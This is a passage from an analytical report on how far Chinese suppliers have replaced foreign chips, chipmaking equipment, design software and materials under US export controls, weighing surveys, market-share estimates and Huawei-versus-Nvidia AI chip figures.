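China's share of world chip production rose by as much as 18 percentage points during 2023, according to data from the research firm TechInsights that Bonnet and colleagues cite. The share fell slightly after the October 2022 rules and again after the November 2023 rules. These before-and-after figures have no comparison group. Bonnet and colleagues think the rise probably came from factories that China had planned years earlier, so they do not attribute it to the controls.

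Klement (2026), in *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties*, describes the same rise as 18% between 2017 and 2023, which is different from 18 percentage points. For example, a share that went from 20% to 38% would have risen by 18 percentage points, or 90%. A country's share can also rise because production falls elsewhere, and the figure combines advanced chips with older ones that the rules never restricted.

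Other trade figures are consistent with Chinese buyers using more Chinese chips. China's chip imports fell after 2022, and its exports of the chip types that Washington restricted fell by about 18% relative to other products. Bonnet and colleagues infer that Chinese customers were buying the additional output. If so, domestic chips were replacing imports, but probably mostly among older types, which Chinese factories could make with equipment they were still allowed to buy.

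A May 2026 version of *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain* concludes that controls by one country may redirect supply chains instead of constraining them. The trade data support this for equipment, but less well for chips, because other countries' chip exports to China did not increase significantly on average.

### What American exporters told the US-China Business Council

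American companies waiting for export licences mostly believe that their Chinese customers could buy something comparable elsewhere. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) reports on a survey that the US-China Business Council ran in July 2026 and published in August. The council represents American companies that do business in China. It received 31 responses, mainly from technology, industrial, energy and healthcare companies.

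The report says that 82% of companies' pending licences covered items with "comparable alternatives from non-US suppliers". That figure has three parts:

- 64% of companies said that both Chinese and other foreign suppliers offered an alternative;
- 9% named only a Chinese supplier;
- 9% named only a supplier from another country.

The share that named a Chinese supplier was therefore 73%, and this is the relevant figure for Chinese substitution.

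The report does not give the number of companies that answered this question. All the percentages match a group of 11, where nine companies are 82% and eight are 73%. If 11 companies answered, sampling error alone gives the 82% a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 98%. The real uncertainty is greater because the companies were not a random sample of exporters, and those with long delays had more reason to reply.

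The council's members also have an interest in easier licensing, and "comparable" was their own judgement. A company seeking permission to sell a product has good reason to say that a refusal would achieve nothing. Even an honest respondent might overlook differences that matter to the buyer, such as how often a machine breaks down.

The survey's 82% is a share of companies, not of licences or sales, so a company with one application counts as much as a company with a hundred. Khalid (2026) misses this in *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* when he applies the figure to "four out of five pending applications". The respondents also came from several industries, so the result may be weak evidence about chips.

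The survey's questions about lost business are more relevant to whether US policy caused substitution. Because of licence delays, 73% of companies reported losing sales to Chinese competitors and 55% reported losing sales to competitors from other countries. More than a third put their losses at tens of millions of dollars or more. These percentages are also consistent with only 11 respondents. The companies were describing sales they had tried to make, so in many cases they probably knew who had won the order. However, they may have blamed delays for sales they would have lost anyway on price or quality.

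These losses came from slow decisions as well as from bans. The Bureau of Industry and Security took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, and two-thirds of the companies surveyed had applications pending for at least three months. A Chinese buyer that cannot wait may switch suppliers even if the bureau eventually approves the sale.

Other surveys found similar complaints. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* also drew on 31 responses, in this case from export compliance staff at large American technology and chip companies, and found that the companies were losing customers to foreign competitors. CSIS recruited the staff through industry associations, which also want faster licensing, and some companies may have answered both surveys. The US-China Business Council's annual survey is larger, with 175 respondents. Nearly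 half said that US export controls and sanctions had affected them, according to Seth's *US firms pay price for Trump's China tariffs, export controls, study finds*. The council's *Member Survey 2026* (2026) adds that a growing share of companies reported lost sales.

Even if the 73% figure is accurate, it does not show that the controls created the Chinese alternatives. Some of those suppliers may have sold comparable products before Washington required a licence, in which case the product was probably not a chokepoint. Others may have entered the market because American companies could no longer deliver, which would fit TechRadar's account. The survey covered what was available in July 2026, so it cannot distinguish between these two cases. To do that, the council would need to ask when each Chinese product first went on sale and whether customers bought it while the American one was still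 freely available.

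## Chipmaking equipment, design software and materials

By late 2026, Chinese toolmakers had eased the chokepoints in etching and deposition. China still relied on foreign suppliers for most lithography machines, design software, advanced photoresist and many spare parts. Chinese factories could not have safely lost all foreign supply in any of these areas.

### Four levels of progress

A Chinese substitute for a foreign product can reach four levels:

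1. A prototype exists.
2. A factory uses it in production, and not only in trials.
3. It wins a substantial share of Chinese purchases, say a fifth or more.
4. Production could continue if all foreign supply and servicing stopped.

A chokepoint is looser once Chinese suppliers have a substantial share, because factories can buy from them instead. It is resolved only at level 4. The level can differ between generations of chips, since a machine that works well at 28 nanometres may be no use at 7.

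| Input | Chinese suppliers | Foreign incumbents | Level reached | Chokepoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etching and deposition | AMEC, Naura, Piotech | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | 3 | Loosened |
| Cleaning | ACM Shanghai | Screen (Japan) | 2 or 3 | Loosened |
| Inspection | Skyverse | KLA (United States) | 2 or 3 | Slightly loosened |
| Lithography for the oldest chips | SMEE | ASML, Nikon | 2 | In place |
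| Immersion lithography | Aishengna | ASML | 1 | In place |
| EUV lithography | None selling a machine | ASML | 1 at most | In place |
| Design software | Empyrean, Primarius | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | 2 | In place |
| Silicon wafers | Shanghai Super Silicon | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO | 2 | In place |
| Advanced photoresist | Nata | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (Japan) | 2 | In place |
| Spare parts | Many small firms | Many specialist firms | 2, for older chips | In place |

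### Where the 35% figure comes from

The most quoted sign of progress is a rise in the Chinese-made share of chipmaking equipment, from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. The China Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body, released this estimate in January 2026, and the reports that followed repeat it without independently confirming it. Jiemian News reported the figures in China, Taiwan's Commercial Times cited Jiemian, and TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) repeated them in English. Van Gerven's *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (2026) also credits the association. The same two percentages appear in CSIS's 2026 article on substitution and in a 2026 report by the US House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP).

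The 35% is almost certainly a share of a year's purchases, although Tom's Hardware, a technology site, describes it as a share of the equipment in use at Chinese factories. Suppose the machines installed by the end of 2024 were worth four years of purchases, and a quarter of them were Chinese. To raise the share of all machines to 35% within a year, Chinese toolmakers would have needed 75% of that year's sales. Spending in China came to $49.3 billion in 2025, according to SEMI, the equipment industry's trade association, so foreign suppliers would have been left with about $12 billion. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA alone had sales there of close to $19 billion in their 2025 financial years, Tom's Hardware reports, which is too much even if part of it was for servicing.

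Even as a share of purchases, the 25% for 2024 looks too high. *Challenges and opportunities for semiconductor equipment facing 15th Five-Year Plan* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a paper in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lists five foreign companies' shares of the Chinese market: Applied Materials 27.4%, Tokyo Electron 16.2%, Lam 14.8%, ASML 10.1% and KLA 6.8%. These add up to 75.3%, which leaves less than 25% for Chinese toolmakers and all other foreign suppliers combined.

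One possible explanation is that the association counted all of Chinese toolmakers' sales. Ye and colleagues put these at 85.3 billion yuan (about $12 billion) in 2024, which is 24% of SEMI's total for that year. Toolmakers also export, and some make machines for other industries. CSIS's 2024 study of the equipment industry reported that Naura got about 18% of its revenue from the battery and solar cell industries. Including such sales would overstate Chinese toolmakers' share of chip factories' purchases.

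Analysts at investment firms give lower estimates. *China Semicap*, a Bernstein Research note (Lin, Rasgon and colleagues, 2026), covers only wafer-processing machines. Zhou and Li (2026), of the Chinese broker Soochow Securities, estimate the share for all equipment.

| Source | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Semiconductor Industry Association | – | 25% | 35% |
| Zhou and Li | – | 20% | 22% (forecast) |
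| Bernstein Research | 15% | 16% | 21% |
| CSIS's own estimate | 9.6% | – | – |

Khalid (2026), in *The Chip War with China Is Failing*, gives another figure for 2024, 13.6%. The figures differ partly because the sources count different things. Bernstein's figures, for example, exclude testing equipment, where Chinese companies do well. In 2024, according to CSET, Chinese companies had 69% of world sales of testers for linear and discrete chips, which are relatively simple.

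The apparent effect of export controls depends on which series is used. CSIS's 2026 article compares the 35% with a share of 10–15% before the controls tightened, which suggests that the share more than doubled. In Bernstein's series, it rose by only six percentage points between 2023 and 2025, nearly all of it in 2025. In Zhou and Li's series, it rose from 13% in 2017 to 20% in 2024, about one point a year under both the early and the later controls. If growth did speed up in 2025, the acceleration coincided with both Beijing's unpublished rule that half the equipment for new capacity should be Chinese and the American restrictions of December 2024.

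CSIS and TrendForce also note that the 35% share beat a 30% target for 2025. The roadmap for Made in China 2025 set a target of 30% of equipment for 20- to 14-nanometre chips. If they mean that target, the 35% share cannot show that China met it, because that share covers all equipment.

### Why older and advanced factories differ

A production line for 28-nanometre logic chips uses about 120 types of equipment, and one for 14-nanometre chips uses about 140, according to Ye and colleagues. The additional types are among the hardest to make and the most likely to face export controls. Chinese toolmakers have also had fewer chances to practise on advanced lines. A factory making older chips can therefore buy Chinese machines for many more of its steps than one making advanced chips.

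The national share therefore depends on which factories are expanding. Suppose Chinese machines make up 40% of equipment spending for older chips and 10% for advanced ones. If total spending is split equally between the two, the overall share is 25%. If 80% goes to equipment for older chips, the overall share rises to 34%, even if Chinese machines have not improved.

This probably does not explain the rise in 2025, because Lin and colleagues report that most of the growth in demand that year was for advanced logic chips. If anything, that would have held the Chinese share down. But the example shows why an average is a poor guide to 7-nanometre production. An average is also a poor guide to the effects of a cut-off, because a production line with Chinese machines at 119 of its 120 steps would still stop if the other machine broke down and nobody could repair it.

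### Etching and deposition

Etching and deposition are the two most important markets for Chinese toolmakers. Lin and colleagues estimate that in 2025 these companies won 31% of Chinese spending on dry etching, which cuts patterns with reactive gas, and 27% of Chinese spending on deposition. Figures relayed by TrendForce put both shares above 40%, but the shares are substantial by either estimate.

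Among Chinese suppliers, AMEC and Naura split sales of etching tools almost equally, and Naura has 65% of deposition tool sales. Naura was the world's fifth-largest toolmaker in 2025, up from eighth in 2022, according to China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026). Naura's third-quarter report for 2025 gave revenue of 27.3 billion yuan, up 34.1%, according to China Electronics News (2026).

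Chinese machines are also used on newer production lines. Piotech's share of one kind of deposition machine at the memory maker YMTC rose from 15% to 30%, TrendForce reports, and more than half of the equipment at YMTC's third factory in Wuhan is reportedly Chinese. China Electronics News describes an AMEC etcher as standard in China's advanced production. The etcher can cut holes 60 times as deep as they are wide, which memory chips with many stacked layers need.

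Foreign companies still supply most of the equipment for the most precise work. Atomic layer deposition machines, which the most advanced chips depend on, build up a film one layer of atoms at a time. Chinese companies had less than 1% of world sales of these machines in 2024, according to CSET. AMEC expected to finish developing more than 20 types of deposition machine that export rules restrict, according to Invest in China's *China narrows semiconductor equipment gap*. This is fairly direct evidence that the controls have influenced what Chinese toolmakers work on, though toolmakers still have to persuade chipmakers to use the finished designs.

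Foreign companies' sales suggest that Chinese factories at first wanted to avoid American suppliers rather than all foreign ones. From 2018 to 2024, Tokyo Electron's revenue in China grew by 25% a year, compared with 12% at Applied Materials and 15% at Lam. But in 2025, Lam's revenue there rose by 36% while Tokyo Electron's fell by 20%. Lin and colleagues attribute this mainly to new factories for advanced logic chips, where Lam is strong and can still sell most of its dry etching machines. If Lam had to stop selling them, those factories would be in trouble, so etching is well short of level 4.

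### Cleaning, polishing and inspection

Chinese companies entered the market for cleaning machines early because the technology is relatively accessible. TrendForce reports that ACM's machines, which clean one wafer at a time, have won orders for Hua Hong's 28-nanometre lines and run there more than 90% of the time, so they are clearly in production use. But Chinese suppliers' sales of cleaning machines grew by only 8% in 2025, which Lin and colleagues found surprisingly slow, and Zhou and Li still put these suppliers' share below 25%. Perhaps ACM and its Chinese competitors have already taken most of the easier orders.

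Polishing machines, which flatten the wafer between steps, are some of the best evidence for TechRadar's account. Chinese companies' share of world sales jumped from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, nearly all of it due to Hwatsing, according to CSET. The October 2022 rules came just before the jump. But Hwatsing grew out of research that Tsinghua University began in 2000, so it had a machine ready when factories went looking for one.

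Inspection machines measure the wafer and find defects so that engineers can reduce them. KLA dominates this market. TrendForce estimates Chinese suppliers' share at 25%, about ten percentage points more than in 2022, but Lin and colleagues put it at 10%, even after growth of 63% in 2025. KLA's revenue in China grew by 28% a year from 2018 to 2024, and Lin and colleagues say it faced very little local competition.

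China is even further behind in equipment for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips used beside AI processors. The Chinese share is below 5%, according to China Electronics News.

### More companies, same machines

The number of Chinese toolmakers is a poor guide to China's progress in chipmaking equipment. Ye and colleagues report that more than five Chinese companies now compete in almost every category of equipment that China can make. They complain that "replacing imports with Chinese products" has turned into replacing one Chinese product with another, as new companies copy existing machines and hire away their rivals' engineers.

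Ye and colleagues give two reasons. American restrictions keep companies from moving to chips below 14 nanometres, so those companies expand into neighbouring products. Local governments and the prospect of a profitable stock market listing also draw in money and new firms. Ye is a senior figure in China's state chip programme and has no obvious reason to play down its results. If the complaint is right, some of the companies in Morgan Stanley's count may be working on chokepoints that other Chinese companies have already eased.

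### Lithography without EUV

ASML's immersion machines are the most advanced lithography machines Chinese factories can legally buy. They use deep ultraviolet light, which has a longer wavelength than EUV, and a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. China accounted for 26% of ASML's deep ultraviolet sales in 2022 and 70% in 2024, according to the House committee.

The Chinese company SMEE sells simpler lithography machines for making the oldest chips. SMEE's staff said at a 2026 trade fair that its systems had entered mass production and that annual sales were growing by double digits, according to City News Service's *Chip Firms Signal 'Localized Supply Chain' at SEMICON China 2026*. China's share of the global lithography market barely changed between 2019 and 2024.

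TrendForce nevertheless cites a Chinese share of 18% for lithography, up about six points from 2022. That figure is hard to reconcile with Bernstein's finding that lithography remains one of the two least localised types of equipment. TrendForce also reports that state-backed organisations placed 421 orders for Chinese lithography machines and components in 2025, worth 850 million yuan in total. The average order was about 2 million yuan (less than $300,000), so most were probably for parts. The total is also only about 0.2% of China's equipment spending. Private purchases would add to it, but they would have to be enormous to bring the Chinese share of lithography to 18%.

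#### The first Chinese immersion machines

In late July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion machines. A day later Potkin (2026), of Reuters, citing a single source, identified the company as Aishengna, founded in August 2023. The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The first were to go to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. ASML makes 130 a year, according to James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

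"Mass production" is therefore a generous description. Potkin's source said the machine needed further testing and was far from matching ASML's. Aishengna remains at level 1 until a factory uses one of its machines to make chips for sale, although deliveries to three large chipmakers would put it close to level 2. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) cites Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, who recalls China announcing a similar breakthrough some years ago and has not yet heard of that machine in mass production.

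The July reports were still a surprise, because in June the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected China to produce immersion machines on a commercial scale only in the mid-2030s. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) treats the reports as evidence against that forecast. Five machines that still need testing do not refute it, but 20 working machines in 2027 would suggest that its date was much too late.

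Aishengna was founded ten months after the October 2022 rules, which fits TechRadar's account. But the 2015 roadmap had already called for a Chinese immersion machine before 2025, according to CSIS's 2024 study, so Aishengna was more than a year behind a plan made before the controls. China also missed the roadmap's target for Chinese companies to supply half of the country's 90-nanometre lithography machines before 2020. These missed targets weaken any claim that the controls put China ahead of schedule, but they don't show that the controls slowed the work, since the targets may have been unrealistic.

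#### Reaching 7 nanometres by repeating exposures

An immersion machine can print the features of a 28-nanometre chip in one exposure. To make finer patterns, a factory splits the design across several masks, the stencils that carry the pattern. It prints widely spaced lines with the first mask, etches them, then prints more lines in the gaps with the next. Each exposure has to line up almost perfectly with the previous ones. Chinese factories have reached 7 nanometres this way.

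Factories can also use deposition and etching to turn one printed line into two. This avoids some of the alignment problems but requires more deposition and etching machines. Without EUV, factories therefore need more of the kinds of equipment that Chinese companies make best, but they also depend more on ASML's immersion machines.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly the costs add up. Suppose a chip has ten very fine layers, a lithography machine can make 4,000 whole-wafer exposures a day, and 1% of chips fail at each exposure.

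| | One exposure per layer | Four exposures per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures per wafer | 10 | 40 |
| Wafers a day | 400 | 100 |
| Chips that survive | 90% | 67% |
| Output, as equivalent perfect wafers | 362 | 67 |

The machine's useful output falls by more than four-fifths. Real factories can use fewer exposures on many layers, and they have fewer failures as they gain experience. But the losses from extra exposures and from failures multiply each other, and the factory also pays for more masks, etching, cleaning and inspection. Zhou and Li note that building a given amount of capacity costs several times as much at 5 nanometres and below as at 28 nanometres.

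The House committee cites an estimate that 5–20% of Huawei's Ascend AI chips work, compared with 60–80% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Repeated exposure is probably part of the reason, but the chips also differ in design, and Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC, has much more experience with advanced production. Each step below 7 nanometres needs more exposures, and the committee says China cannot make 5-nanometre chips at scale.

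China might avoid some of the problem by changing designs, as Huawei did with its base stations, without anyone in the country matching ASML. Ye and colleagues favour a type of transistor called FD-SOI, which can be made with lithography one or two generations less advanced and 20% fewer types of equipment. They believe Chinese machines and materials could largely support it.

#### Reports of a Chinese EUV machine

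Chinese scientists have reportedly built an EUV machine in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen. According to CSIS's 2026 article, former ASML engineers assembled it partly from components of older ASML machines bought second-hand. James reports that it had not made any chips as of August 2026, which makes it a prototype at best. Even if it could make chips, China could not build many more without its own source of the components, so level 4 would remain a long way off.

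In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt light source for an EUV machine. The company said that 90% of it was Chinese-made and that mass production was three to five years away, according to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*. A commercial machine needs a far more powerful source, since brighter light lets a factory expose more wafers an hour. The light source alone is not even a prototype of an EUV machine, which also needs mirrors and equipment to position the wafer.

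The experts Jo interviewed doubted that China could produce a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn suggested that China was publicising prototypes partly to persuade Washington that its restrictions were pointless. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, pointed to the pressure on state-funded projects to show results. South Korea competes with China in chips, so its experts may be inclined to play down Chinese progress. But they were right that neither announcement involved a machine in production. China now looks unlikely to meet its target of making EUV machines before 2030.

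### Design software

Chinese chip designers still depend on software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, according to the House committee, even though Beijing supports Empyrean and Primarius as alternatives. Design software is a level 2 product because designers can use Chinese programs for parts of the work. There is no good evidence that Chinese suppliers have a large share of the market for software used to design advanced chips.

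Chip design software can be harder to replace than a machine. It has to match the factory's manufacturing process, and a factory has little reason to support software that few customers use. A new supplier therefore has to win over designers and factories at the same time. A designer who has lost access to updates might finish an existing chip, but would find it harder to start one for a newer process.

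China's behaviour in 2025 suggests that design software was still a serious chokepoint. After Washington restricted the software that May, China regained access by bargaining over rare earth magnets, not by switching to Empyrean. The restriction lasted only weeks, which was too short to show how well Chinese designers would cope without foreign software.

The companies may also have kept supplying prohibited buyers. The House committee reports that Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for unlawfully exporting design software to China's National University of Defense Technology. Illegal copies and front companies could soften the effect of a cut-off, but their use is a sign that Chinese buyers depend on the software.

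### Wafers, photoresist and other chemicals

The wafer maker Shanghai Super Silicon is past the prototype stage, but its world market share of about 1.6% gives little reason to think China could replace all its imports.

Photoresist for immersion lithography is a narrower chokepoint, and probably a tighter one. Jiangsu Nata Opto-electronic Material developed one of China's first photoresists for the argon fluoride lasers used in these machines. Its 2024 revenue from these photoresists was just over 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), and the company said it kept supply stable in 2025, according to China Daily. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the immersion version of these photoresists, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*.

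Sources at SMIC and Hua Hong told China Daily that China had made "significant progress" in its ability to make photoresist. That may well be true, but changing suppliers is risky for a factory because a slightly different chemical can spoil thousands of wafers before anyone finds the cause. Photoresist also degrades in storage, so factories can't stockpile it for years, as they can with machines.

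Other chemicals vary too much to assess as a group. According to CSIS, Zhejiang province set five-year goals in January 2026 for Chinese photoresist, specialist gases and the high-purity metal targets that deposition machines use as a source of material. The goals suggest that officials there still saw gaps in all three.

American controls explain China's work on wafers and photoresist less well than its work on etching, because the leading suppliers of wafers and photoresist are Japanese. Chinese chipmakers might still fear that Japan would follow the United States in restricting these exports, as it did with equipment in 2023.

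### Spare parts and servicing

A high share of Chinese machines does not make China independent of foreign suppliers, mainly because the machines can still rely on foreign parts. A Naura machine counts as Chinese in the market share figures even if some of its critical parts are foreign. A chipmaking machine contains tens of thousands of precision parts, including vacuum pumps, gas flow meters, power supplies and the chucks that hold the wafer. Ye and colleagues report that Chinese parts often fall short of the precision and reliability that toolmakers and chip factories require, and they call this a chokepoint that China urgently needs to resolve.

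Ye and colleagues say that China has achieved initial control over its own equipment and parts for older chips, but their description of the parts industry suggests that this control is limited. Chinese companies may be able to supply some equipment or parts for most steps, but not at the quality and volume that would let every factory keep operating as before.

Foreign machines need regular repairs, software updates and replacement parts. The House committee cites a December 2025 Financial Times report that Chinese factories were upgrading older ASML machines with second-hand components and help from outside engineers. The upgraded machines worked well enough for the factories to keep making 7-nanometre chips. This shows that China could cope with a ban on servicing for some time, but not for how long. The supply of second-hand parts will eventually run out, and proposals in Congress would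 restrict servicing further.

A total cut-off would probably reduce production gradually. Factories would use up their stocks, take parts from idle machines and keep their best lines running. More Chinese replacements would be available for lines that make older chips. Output from 7-nanometre lines would fall sooner because they use each lithography machine so heavily.

### CSIS and the House committee

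CSIS's 2026 article concludes that the controls have mainly sped up the use of Chinese products, while the House committee concludes that China's progress in AI still depends on Western supply. These conclusions are less contradictory than they sound, because foreign companies still have most of the equipment market even if the Chinese share has risen to 21% or 35%. The committee calculates that China spent $38 billion on products and services from major foreign toolmakers in 2024.

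CSIS and the committee also agree that Chinese toolmakers have gained ground, particularly in etching and deposition, and that China has struggled to get beyond 7 nanometres. CSIS's report of an EUV prototype is compatible with the committee's view that the EUV ban has held, because a prototype is not production. Much of their disagreement is about emphasis. CSIS looks at how quickly Chinese factories are changing suppliers, while the committee considers what would happen if foreign suppliers left. The committee also bases its conclusion partly on imported memory, AI chips and computing power, not just equipment.

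CSIS and the committee differ on where the new machines are going. CSIS thinks the gains "probably" come from equipment for older chips, while the committee says Chinese machines are moving onto more advanced lines. Naura supplies more than 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines, and ACM's orders from Hua Hong are for the same generation, which supports CSIS's view. Piotech's gains at YMTC and AMEC's deep etching support the committee's. Both are probably right, with most sales going to older factories and a growing minority to advanced ones.

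The main dispute is over whether a ban stops China from developing its own version of a technology. The committee says countrywide bans can, and its main example is EUV. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, and seven years later no Chinese factory has one in production. But EUV machines are also the hardest machines in the industry to make, so China might well have failed without a ban. The committee also lists immersion machines among the equipment that China cannot make, but the July reports about Aishengna weaken that claim.

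The CSIS article says the controls spurred the shift to Chinese suppliers. It cites another CSIS study, which found that Chinese chipmakers' removal of American equipment was greatly slowing the growth of many American toolmakers' sales to China. That is good evidence that buyers changed their behaviour. But the article also describes government orders to buy Chinese machines, and it cannot separate the effect of those orders from that of the controls.

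Across types of equipment, the difficulty of the technology explains Chinese companies' progress better than the strictness of the controls, as Bernstein's 2024 analysis found for the chip industry as a whole. Chinese companies have won almost a third of Chinese spending on dry etching, where most American machines are still on sale, and have no machine in production in EUV, where the ban is complete, so neither argument fully fits the pattern. Within a single type of machine, a ban may still have led to extra orders for Chinese suppliers.

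## AI chips, memory and the supply of computing power

Chinese companies now make about half of the AI chips sold in China, up from 41% in 2025. But at the end of 2025 about two-thirds of the computing power available to Chinese AI developers still came from foreign chips, counting those they smuggled in or rented abroad. Many of the chips sold as Chinese also contain foreign parts.

### Chinese makers' share of the home market

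Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press that the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). Its share has since fallen steeply. In 2025 Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million of the 4 million AI cards sold in China, according to figures from the market research firm IDC in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). Huawei shipped about 812,000 and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, shipped 265,000, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. In the first half of 2026, IDC counted 678,000 cards from Nvidia and 572,000 from Huawei, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

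Bernstein Research's estimates, reported in TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025), are close to IDC's for 2025.

| Period | Estimate by | Nvidia | Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | Huang | about 95% | – |
| 2024 | Bernstein | 66% | – |
| 2025 | Bernstein | 54% | – |
| 2025 | IDC | 55% | 41% |
| January to June 2026 | IDC | 34% | at least 47% |
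| 2026, forecast | TrendForce | – | about 50% |
| 2026, forecast | Bernstein | 8% | up to 80% |

The 47% covers only Huawei, T-Head, Cambricon, Baidu's chip unit Kunlunxin and Hygon. IDC tracked six other Chinese makers, so Chinese makers' full share is higher, though it cannot exceed 66%. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) puts it above half.

TrendForce's forecast of 50%, from *China’s CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (2025), looks about right so far. TrendForce assumed that imports such as Nvidia's H200 would take nearly 30% of the market. TMTPost published Bernstein's forecast three days before President Trump announced that the H200 could be exported to China, so Bernstein probably expected tighter controls. Some analysts go further and expect Chinese makers to supply 90% of the home market, according to Tom's Hardware's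 *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

IDC counts cards, which differ greatly in computing power. A B200, one of Nvidia's recent chips, calculates about 17 times as fast as an H20, judging by figures in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC does not say which products make up Nvidia's 34%. IDC's count of 678,000 Nvidia cards is also hard to reconcile with Huang's statement, quoted by Tom's Hardware, that Nvidia had "dropped to zero" in China. He may have meant only the advanced chips that Nvidia itself sells there, while IDC may have included cards that arrived by other routes.

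A survey of buyers gives a lower figure. In a Bloomberg survey, Chinese executives expected to spend 46% of their AI chip budgets on domestic products over the next 12 months, up from 30%, according to TrendForce's *Chinese Firms Reportedly Raise Domestic AI Chip Budget Share*. Fortune (2026) reports that the 60 executives surveyed worked at software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies, so the results may not reflect the cloud companies that buy the most chips.

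#### How the share can rise without more Chinese chips

Suppose Chinese makers sell 100,000 chips a year and foreign makers sell 400,000. The Chinese share can reach half in two very different ways.

| | Chinese chips | Imported chips | Total | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 | 20% |
| Imports shrink | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 50% |
| Chinese output grows | 400,000 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 50% |

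If imports shrink and Chinese production stays the same, Chinese chipmakers' market share rises by 30 percentage points, but Chinese AI developers get less than half as many chips as before.

Huawei's share of its and Nvidia's combined shipments rose from 20% to 46% in the year to the first half of 2026, with Huawei's growth and Nvidia's decline contributing about equally. Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, while Nvidia's fell by 44% from about 1.2 million. Nvidia's decline alone would have raised Huawei's share to 31%, and Huawei's growth alone would have raised it to 32%.

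Huawei's growth was also uneven. It shipped about 500,000 chips in the second half of 2025 and 572,000 in the first half of 2026, an increase of only 10–20%.

Beijing also helped keep Nvidia out of China. Chinese companies need its approval to import Nvidia chips that US rules allow, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026). Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for Chinese customers by early March 2026, then reportedly halted production while it waited for Beijing's approval, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Earlier US controls may have made Beijing warier of foreign chips, but Beijing's decision, rather than a US ban, directly kept the H200 out of the Chinese market.

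### Huawei's chips and Nvidia's

Huawei's main AI chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions. The 950PR is for processing a user's request, which takes a lot of calculation. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of the year, has faster memory for generating the answer. *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, compares both versions with Nvidia's B300.

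| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second, in petaflops | 2 | 2 | 13.5 |
| Memory bandwidth, in terabytes per second | 1.6 | 4 | 8 |
| Assumed price | – | $20,000 | $40,000 |

A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second, here with numbers stored at very low precision. Bandwidth is how fast data can move between the memory and the processor. The B300 calculates nearly seven times as fast as either Ascend but has only twice the 950DT's bandwidth. For work that depends mainly on bandwidth, the 950DT could be as good value as the B300, if Epoch AI's guess at its price is right.

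At the higher precision that analysts often use for comparisons, the 950DT has about half the computing speed of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Nvidia's software also uses its hardware more efficiently, so the difference in practice is probably larger.

Huawei also makes fewer chips than Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship about 60% more chips in the second half of the year than IDC counted in the first. Huawei's 2026 output would match the total computing speed of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia's would match that of 23 million. Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei.

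SMIC, which makes chips for Huawei, contributes to the gap. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process that Nvidia's next chips will use. Tom's Hardware reports that JP Morgan estimates SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, while TSMC takes about three months for similar technology.

Huawei plans to double its chips' performance with each of the next two generations. Even if it succeeds, the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, would be its first chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, released in late 2024. McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, similarly concludes that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia. Epoch AI's forecast assumes that China will not produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, so it could be too pessimistic if China does so sooner.

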